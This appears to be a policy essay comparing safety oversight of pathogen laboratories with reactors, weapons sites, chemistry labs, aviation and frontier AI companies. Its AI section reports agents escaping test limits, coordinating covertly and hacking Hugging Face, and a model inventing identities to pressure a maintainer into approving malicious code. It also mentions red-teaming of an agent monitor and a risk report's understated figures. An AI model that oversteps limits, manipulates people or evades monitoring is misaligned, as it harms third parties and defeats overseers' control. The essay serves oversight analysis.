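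The group had asked for genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The sequences could show whether the virus entered people once or several times, and one infected laboratory worker could not easily explain several separate entries. The market records could lead investigators to farms where related viruses might still circulate. Laboratory notebooks and freezer inventories could show whether anyone held a close relative of the virus before the outbreak, and staff health records could show whether anyone fell ill at a time consistent with a laboratory origin.

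American grant records cover only the work that American money paid for, so they can't replace the laboratories' own records. China maintains that it has shared what it had. Some Western governments also left the group short of evidence, because it did not have the intelligence reports behind their suspicions.

A government's refusal to release records is weaker evidence of a laboratory accident the more often innocent governments also refuse, though people often treat it as proof of guilt. Suppose someone puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent before asking for the records. Suppose also that governments withhold records nine times in ten after an accident, and six times in ten when there was none, out of pride, habit or fear of giving critics material. A refusal then multiplies the odds of an accident by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises the chance only from 20 to 27 per cent. If the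 government instead hands the records over, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, even before anyone reads them.

These figures are invented and are not evidence about covid in particular, but they show how routine secrecy hurts an innocent laboratory. In a country where publication is normal, silence would be a strong warning. Where officials withhold nearly everything, outsiders learn very little from a refusal, and a laboratory that did nothing wrong cannot prove it unless somebody outside the government's control already has copies of its records.

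## How reactors, chemistry laboratories and aviation handle the same tasks

Other dangerous fields also need someone to license work, inspect it, learn of accidents, investigate them and punish violators. The American agencies that oversee reactors and aircraft do much of this more openly than the overseers of pathogen research. University chemistry has less outside oversight than reactors or aviation, but it is probably the closest match to pathogen research because it also takes place in many small laboratories, where students do much of the work.

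### Permission to operate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses each civilian reactor and the people who operate it. Each reactor licence comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on matters such as fuel temperature. The NRC does not own the reactors it regulates. Its powers extend to other federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement-science agency, which runs a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland.

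Unlike a select-agent registration, the NIST reactor's licence no longer expires. The NRC removed the 2029 expiry date in March 2026, after NIST applied on the grounds that the reactor posed a low risk. James Adams, who directs the NIST centre that runs the reactor, described the change in slides published with Vanek (2026), *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*. The reactor's safety analysis is still reviewed every five years.

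No federal agency licenses university chemistry laboratories as such. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, but it delegates much of the technical checking to the manufacturers' employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software. So even a strict licensing system can depend on what the applicant chooses to disclose.

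### The 2021 accident at the NIST reactor

On 4 January 2021, operators refuelled the NIST reactor and failed to make sure that one of its 30 fuel elements was latched in place. Video later showed that the element had latched at first and probably came loose when operators checked its height. The evening shift then did the final check wrongly. Over the next month, the element shifted as operators started and stopped the cooling pumps.

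NIST started the reactor on the morning of 3 February. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report* (2022) describes what followed. At about 9:10 the power suddenly dropped. Ninety seconds later, radiation in the exhaust stack triggered an alarm and the reactor shut down automatically. NIST declared an alert at 9:16 and notified the NRC at 9:45. Six workers had radioactive contamination on them. Nobody outside could have received more than 0.5 millirem, compared with an annual public limit of 100.

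NRC inspectors arrived on 9 February, and NIST held a public meeting the next day. On 2 March, NIST reported that the fuel had exceeded its temperature limit. Part of the element had melted. The NRC published interim findings ten weeks after the accident and its final inspection report in March 2022. The final report listed seven apparent violations, five of which NIST had identified and reported itself. The inspectors also thought NIST's analysis of the causes was incomplete because it did not address weaknesses in the safety culture.

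The two agencies then settled the case through a mediator. The resulting order, NRC's *National Institute of Standards and Technology, Center for Neutron Research* (2022), records their agreement that the violations would normally rank at the highest severity level. The NRC could have proposed a penalty of up to $432,000 but waived it because of the repairs and reforms NIST had made or promised. The order made those promises legally binding.

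The licence gave the NRC much more power over NIST than the waiver might suggest. Once the fuel had exceeded the temperature limit, the reactor could not restart without the NRC's approval. The NRC did not have to prove that anybody had lied or been careless, and it could wait until the evidence satisfied it. It approved the restart on 9 March 2023.

The reactor was not ready when the NRC permitted its restart. Fuel debris remained after the first clean-up, and NIST decided in 2024 to shut down for a second. The NRC's public summary, *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, was last updated in June 2023 and still describes the reactor as gradually returning to full power. The reactor started up again in August 2026, according to Physics Today's *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure* (2026). The clean-up and related work had cost tens of millions of dollars,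 far more than the penalty the NRC waived. In the March slides, Adams described the number of licensed operators as critically low and warned that any departure would have an impact.

### What the inspectors had missed

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General investigated the NRC's oversight as well as the accident. The office's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) found that inspectors made an average of 14 direct observations a year at NIST from 2016 to 2020, when their guidance recommended about 37. They never watched operators check the latches during those five years.

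The inspectors read the refuelling logs, which recorded partly latched fuel elements on four occasions, but reported no problems with fuel handling. One NRC official said there was no time to study the logs closely because the guidance allowed about four hours for the whole inspection of fuel movements. An official also recalled that the written procedure told operators to line up a tool with a mark that didn't exist. Inspectors could have discovered this only by watching the work or talking to the people who did it.

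The NRC Office of the Inspector General found a similar problem at four large research reactors besides NIST's. It reviewed five years of inspections at each and found that inspectors had watched fuel movements in only one of the 20 reactor-years. The NRC's legal mandate may have encouraged this, because it directs the agency to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors that will protect the public and allow varied research.

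The NRC oversees nuclear power plants much more closely than research reactors. It keeps two resident inspectors at each operating power plant but none at research reactors. These inspectors are NRC employees with offices at the plant, so they can watch a repair or enter the control room without arranging a visit, and they learn what an ordinary day looks like.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce inspections even at the power plants. Together with other changes made in 2025 or still proposed, this would cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the plants' performance has improved since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of effort but found very little. That argument is reasonable where inspectors watch the work every day, but it would have been a poor one at NIST, where inspectors reported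 few problems because they mostly read paperwork.

### Los Alamos and its weekly reports

The Energy Department, not the NRC, oversees safety at most nuclear weapons sites, which it owns and pays contractors to run. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to check the department from outside. GAO suggests that Congress may have recognised that a department overseeing itself would trade off safety against production. The DNFSB can investigate and make recommendations, to which the department must respond publicly, but the board cannot fine anyone.

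The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has resident inspectors at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which makes plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. They write a short public report on each week's events. In spring 2026, the *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) described a torn waste bag that had spread contamination along a corridor, leaving a trail of brown, sticky material. Three weeks later, DNFSB reported that workers had altered a ventilation duct without telling the operations centre. Staff there noticed the next day and declared a violation of the safety requirements. At the end of May, DNFSB reported that the federal office supervising the laboratory's contractor was about 75 per cent staffed and expected to lose more people, many of them involved in safety oversight.

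A weapons laboratory can publish this much without revealing how to build a weapon, so a pathogen laboratory like the one at Fort Detrick could probably publish similar facts about torn gloves, ventilation faults and vacancies.

Publishing the problems has not been enough to fix them. In June 2026 a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling plutonium. The DNFSB counted it as the fourth preventable glove-box fire since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Federal officials said most glove boxes at the facility lacked the required automatic fire suppression.

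The DNFSB itself has become much weaker. It should have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. GAO reported that the board lost its quorum in January 2025, for the second time in two years. By that October it had one member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

The Energy Department has also refused to give the DNFSB information. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) lists unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, and operational databases among the items withheld. Without those schedules, a resident inspector may be on site during hazardous work but miss it by being in another building. The department has linked the board's unanswered requests to its lack of a quorum. The board replied that the department's legal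 duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has (DNFSB, 2026). In a July report to Congress, it warned that the refusals had coincided with a considerable increase in production (DNFSB, 2026).

### Texas Tech and the Chemical Safety Board

On 7 January 2010 an explosion at Texas Tech University injured a graduate student's face and one eye, and he lost three fingers. He was working on explosives for a detection programme that the Department of Homeland Security funded through a subaward from Northeastern University. The lead scientists had set a limit of 100 milligrams but had told only some of the students. No rule required him and a younger colleague to ask before making more, and they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, so that one batch would supply all their tests.

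The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings. It is separate from the agencies that write and enforce the rules. The CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* found failures at every level above the injured student. The university's safety staff had inspected the chemistry laboratories and found violations, but often nobody corrected them. The inspectors had no power to close a laboratory, and they reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over the scientists. Some lead scientists thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them.

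There had also been a warning about three years earlier, when a student in the same research groups confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of explosive. The lead scientist noticed at a meeting and divided the explosive into safer amounts. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups.

The grant required a committee to approve experiments with recombinant DNA in advance but set no such condition for explosives. After the accident, Texas Tech made its biosafety committee responsible for approving explosives experiments, and the committee recorded a new limit of 50 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the work, began requiring a safety plan and an independent expert review in all similar agreements, though it could have imposed both conditions before anyone was hurt.

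The CSB published its findings on 19 October 2011, 21 months after the explosion. It urged the American Chemical Society to write guidance on judging hazards in laboratories (CSB 2011), but had no power to require this. The federal workplace regulator could not have punished the university either, because federal workplace law does not cover state employees and Texas had not extended equivalent rules to them.

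The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had gathered information on 120 university laboratory accidents since 2001, but no national system counted such accidents. Since 2020, companies and institutions have had to notify the CSB within eight hours of any chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. They still do not have to report a near miss like the one involving 30 grams.

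The CSB's survival is also uncertain. In 2025 its budget was about $14 million, and the White House proposed to stop funding it and close it by the end of September 2026. Congress decides the budget, so the proposal could not close the CSB by itself. But having to justify its existence every year puts the CSB in a weak position to criticise powerful industries.

### The prosecution at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a chemical that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She was not wearing a protective coat, and her clothes caught fire. She died of her burns 18 days later.

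California's workplace rules do cover state universities. The state regulator fined UCLA about $32,000, and its investigators later recommended criminal charges. In December 2011, prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory, with felony violations of workplace-safety law. The board settled in 2012 by accepting responsibility, promising safety reforms and funding a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. Harran's 2014 agreement required him to do 800 hours of community service, pay $10,000 to a burn centre and teach for several summers. He did not plead guilty, and a court dismissed the case in 2018.

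Sangji's family thought the agreement was far too lenient. Even so, the agreement showed professors across the country that a prosecutor might hold the head of a laboratory responsible for training and protective clothing. None of the three pathogen prosecutions described earlier concerned the safety of laboratory staff. But the UCLA case took almost ten years from the fire to the dismissal, and it began only because Sangji died. If the accident had happened at a public university in Texas, the workplace regulator would have had no rules to enforce.

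### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. They told their own company, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has received the reports on the FAA's behalf since 1976.

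Anyone involved in flying, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form that carries the person's name, and put selected reports in a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can deal with it.

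A report also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

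NASA does not protect the identity of people who report crimes or accidents. It passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA and publishes its conclusions, but like the CSB it can only make recommendations.

Reports do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB soon found records showing that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

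### The fields side by side

The table applies GAO's five elements to each field. "Pathogens" means American research, including laboratories outside the select-agent rules.

| Element | Research reactors | Los Alamos | University chemistry | Aviation | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong: the NRC owns no reactors | Mixed: the Energy Department oversees its own site; the DNFSB is separate | Weak day to day; the CSB is independent | Strong for investigations; manufacturers do some of the FAA's checking | Weak: CDC and APHIS own laboratories, and committees belong to the institution |
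| Ability to perform reviews | Full access, but little observation before 2021 | Inspectors on site, but the department withholds some records | Few routine inspections from outside | Wide access and automatic flight data | Good for select agents, poor elsewhere |
| Technical expertise | Strong, but short of time | Strong, but most DNFSB seats were empty in 2025 | Safety staff cannot know every experiment | Strong, though manufacturers know more | Varies between committees |
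| Transparency | Named inspection reports and orders | Weekly public reports | Detailed reports on a few accidents | Accident reports and anonymised near misses | National totals, and committee minutes of uneven quality |
| Enforcement authority | Can fine, change a licence or block a restart | The DNFSB can only recommend | Depends on the state and the funder | The FAA can ground aircraft and suspend licences | Can suspend select-agent work; otherwise mostly through funding |

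The ratings are rough judgements. Differences between the fields also limit what pathogen overseers can copy. The NIST reactor had 30 fuel elements, and a missing one would leave an obvious gap, whereas a scientist can grow a new culture from a trace of an old one without changing the inventory. Radiation is also easy to detect. The alarm at NIST took 90 seconds to sound, while doctors needed more than nine weeks to confirm the *Brucella* infection at Texas A&M. Regulators therefore can't require labs to shut down automatically after a release that no instrument detects.

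The United States has only a few dozen research reactors, and they are hard to hide. By contrast, it had 230 registered holders of select agents at the end of 2024, and an unknown number of other high-containment laboratories. Placing two resident inspectors with each registered holder would take 460 people, many of whom would spend most days watching routine work. But only eight of the holders had approval to work at BSL-4, and 16 inspectors could cover those. The inspectors would need the same training as the staff to enter the laboratories, and regular rotation to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff. This seems affordable for the small number of sites that handle the most dangerous microbes.

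Other practices do not depend on the physics of radiation or the number of sites. If Congress relaxed the limits on disclosure, the select-agent programme could publish inspection findings, with security details removed, once a laboratory has fixed the faults. It could also write restart conditions into a laboratory's registration, so that certain failures, such as shipping a live pathogen as dead, would automatically halt that kind of work until the regulator approved a restart. At present the regulator generally has to decide to suspend the work.

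Aviation's immunity would be harder to transfer. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar has probably recorded it and that a controller may report it, so immunity is worth having. A technician who drops a flask alone may be the only person who knows, and immunity is little reason to report it if staying silent carries almost no risk. The technician may also fear a supervisor, who controls their references and perhaps their visa, more than any regulator. NIH's proposed centre for confidential near-miss reports would therefore need to keep reporters' names from their employers as well as from the government, and it would probably learn most from accidents that more than one person saw.

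## Applying the same tests to companies developing frontier AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, now face many of the same questions as high-containment laboratories. They privately build and test systems with dangerous abilities, and outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. Legislators are considering remedies that other fields already use, including resident inspectors like those at nuclear power plants.

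### How far the comparison holds

In July 2026, several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got past the limits OpenAI had set for a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a science committee in Britain's House of Commons, described the incident in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what reporting requirements applied and whether the minister thought them adequate.

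An overseer's own test can also go wrong. Anthropic, another frontier developer, has said its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to a summary published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The model did this during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

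These incidents look like containment failures, but the comparison with laboratories is weaker elsewhere. A model is a set of files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Someone could use the copy to cause harm anywhere, so people who live near the company's offices have no special stake in its work, and a local committee like Boston's would make little sense. Researchers have counted deaths from laboratory accidents, but the catastrophes that AI laws address are mostly forecasts. Overseers therefore have to judge how quickly a model's abilities are growing without a long record of accidents to guide them.

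Federal agencies have less financial control over AI companies than over university virologists, because the companies can rely on investors and customers. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research does little to change this, since it exempts most purely computational work from its ban. But AI companies are much easier to find than private pathogen laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five.

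### The duties companies already have

The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three rely on safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will assess and limit the worst risks from its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this approach. This approach gives companies a good deal of freedom to set their own limits, whereas a regulator approves the limits in a reactor licence.

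SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing their frameworks. The RAISE Act also uses revenue to identify large developers. The law firm DLA Piper's note *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws on frontier developers.

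The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office. They may have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help reduce the risks, so European officials may see more than the public.

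The state laws also cover "critical safety incidents". *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the definition generally requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. It also includes a model that uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents might meet that description, but somebody would first have to decide whether they had deceived the company or just done something unexpected, a decision similar to the one the University of Wisconsin had to make about a loose air hose.

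Employees may be the only people who know about an incident involving an unreleased model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed stronger whistleblower protection among the aims of SB 53 when it was still a bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. One of them believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, though this is only one side's account. Whether a whistleblower law would protect them depends on what they disclosed and to whom.

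Accounts from mid-2025 describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they were final, so anyone who needs a reporting deadline, the exact whistleblower terms or the maximum fine should check the current legal texts. California is still working out how to implement SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California. The law may soon change too. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 7 December that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

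The US federal government has acted mostly without new legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the Trump administration already effectively requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In Britain, AISI tests the most capable models before companies deploy them, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But in September MPs were still asking whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

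### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of a frontier company so far was by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. If each model helps to build the next, a company could get further ahead of the people trying to assess its risks.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented".

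METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-October that Anthropic was giving METR researchers the same kind of access as employees, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team behind this assessment did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

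Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The public part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably doubt that the pace had doubled, but METR's confidence rested partly on evidence it could not publish.

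Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. This evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

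### What the August risk report understated

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it suggested that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

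Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was "less than two", but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so "less than two" made the company's position sound more definite than it was.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

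In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic based part of its case on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

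Anthropic broadly accepted the November findings. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Who should see the evidence

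A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026). White repeated that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's findings hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

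Anthropic's argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and publishing a guide to faster research would work against that. A company is also more likely to open its files voluntarily if it can control what an evaluator publishes. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if there would otherwise be no report.

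But this is a much stronger reason to keep the material from competitors than from a government. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In American pathogen oversight, the Federal Select Agent Program can already read a laboratory's security plan without having to publish it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians, but that would justify strict handling rules or a secure reading room before it justified a refusal. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to see the full report, and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

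Critics object more broadly to oversight that depends on a company's consent. In September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups called for compulsory, independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Readers of the August risk report could not have known that the private version was less certain, which partly supports the critics. But they eventually learned of the difference because Anthropic showed METR both versions and let it describe them.

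A good laboratory inspector would return to check that a fault had been fixed, but an AI company can also report a fix that nobody outside has checked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

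### The present arrangements against the five elements

These are rough judgements, mainly about the United States, on the same five elements that GAO uses for select agents.

| Element | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mixed | METR takes no payment for its assessments, but relies on companies for access |
| Ability to perform reviews | Weak | A company can refuse a request or drop a check |
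| Technical expertise | Good, but thin | Outside evaluators understand the work, but a small team can answer only narrow questions |
| Transparency | Mixed | Companies publish frameworks and reports, but the public often cannot see the evidence behind them |
| Enforcement authority | Weak federally | State laws impose duties, but Congress has not passed a law specifically to let the government block a dangerous model |

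Independence is the most disputed of the five. METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties might make an evaluator too quick to see danger, while dependence on access might make it too lenient, and the two biases do not necessarily cancel out.

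More staff would be affordable. Keeping a team the size of METR's at five companies all year would take 12 or 13 people. A regulator would need many more people to cover cybersecurity, biological risks and other areas, but still far fewer than it would need to put resident inspectors in every registered pathogen laboratory.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

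| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
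| Limits on the pace of development | Yes, if the regulator requires them | Not directly | Not directly |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later the draft. Government evaluators would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can help build its successor without being released. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

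The regulator could limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce the limit on growth, the regulator would need the kind of internal data that METR saw, because estimates from published benchmarks vary too widely, from 1.1 to 2.9.

The other two bills would leave evaluation to outside organisations, which might be easier to staff but would raise questions about who chooses and pays them. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an earlier blueprint, suggested that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies. But it warned that a check before release would be limited by the capacity of the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI. Congress could pass the SAFE AI Act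 and then fail to fund the evaluators, or leave posts empty as it has at the board that oversees Los Alamos.

The FRONTIER Act began with broader political support. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer draft that would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought overriding the states would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and only the SAFE AI Act now has a Republican sponsor.

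Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, much as research institutions pay commercial biosafety committees.

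An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The high threshold would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but the government would have to show that disaster was imminent. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, could keep the NIST reactor shut until it was satisfied that restarting was safe.

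The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures, probably including the resident evaluators, would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, its models would improve in that time about as much as in three years at the earlier rate.
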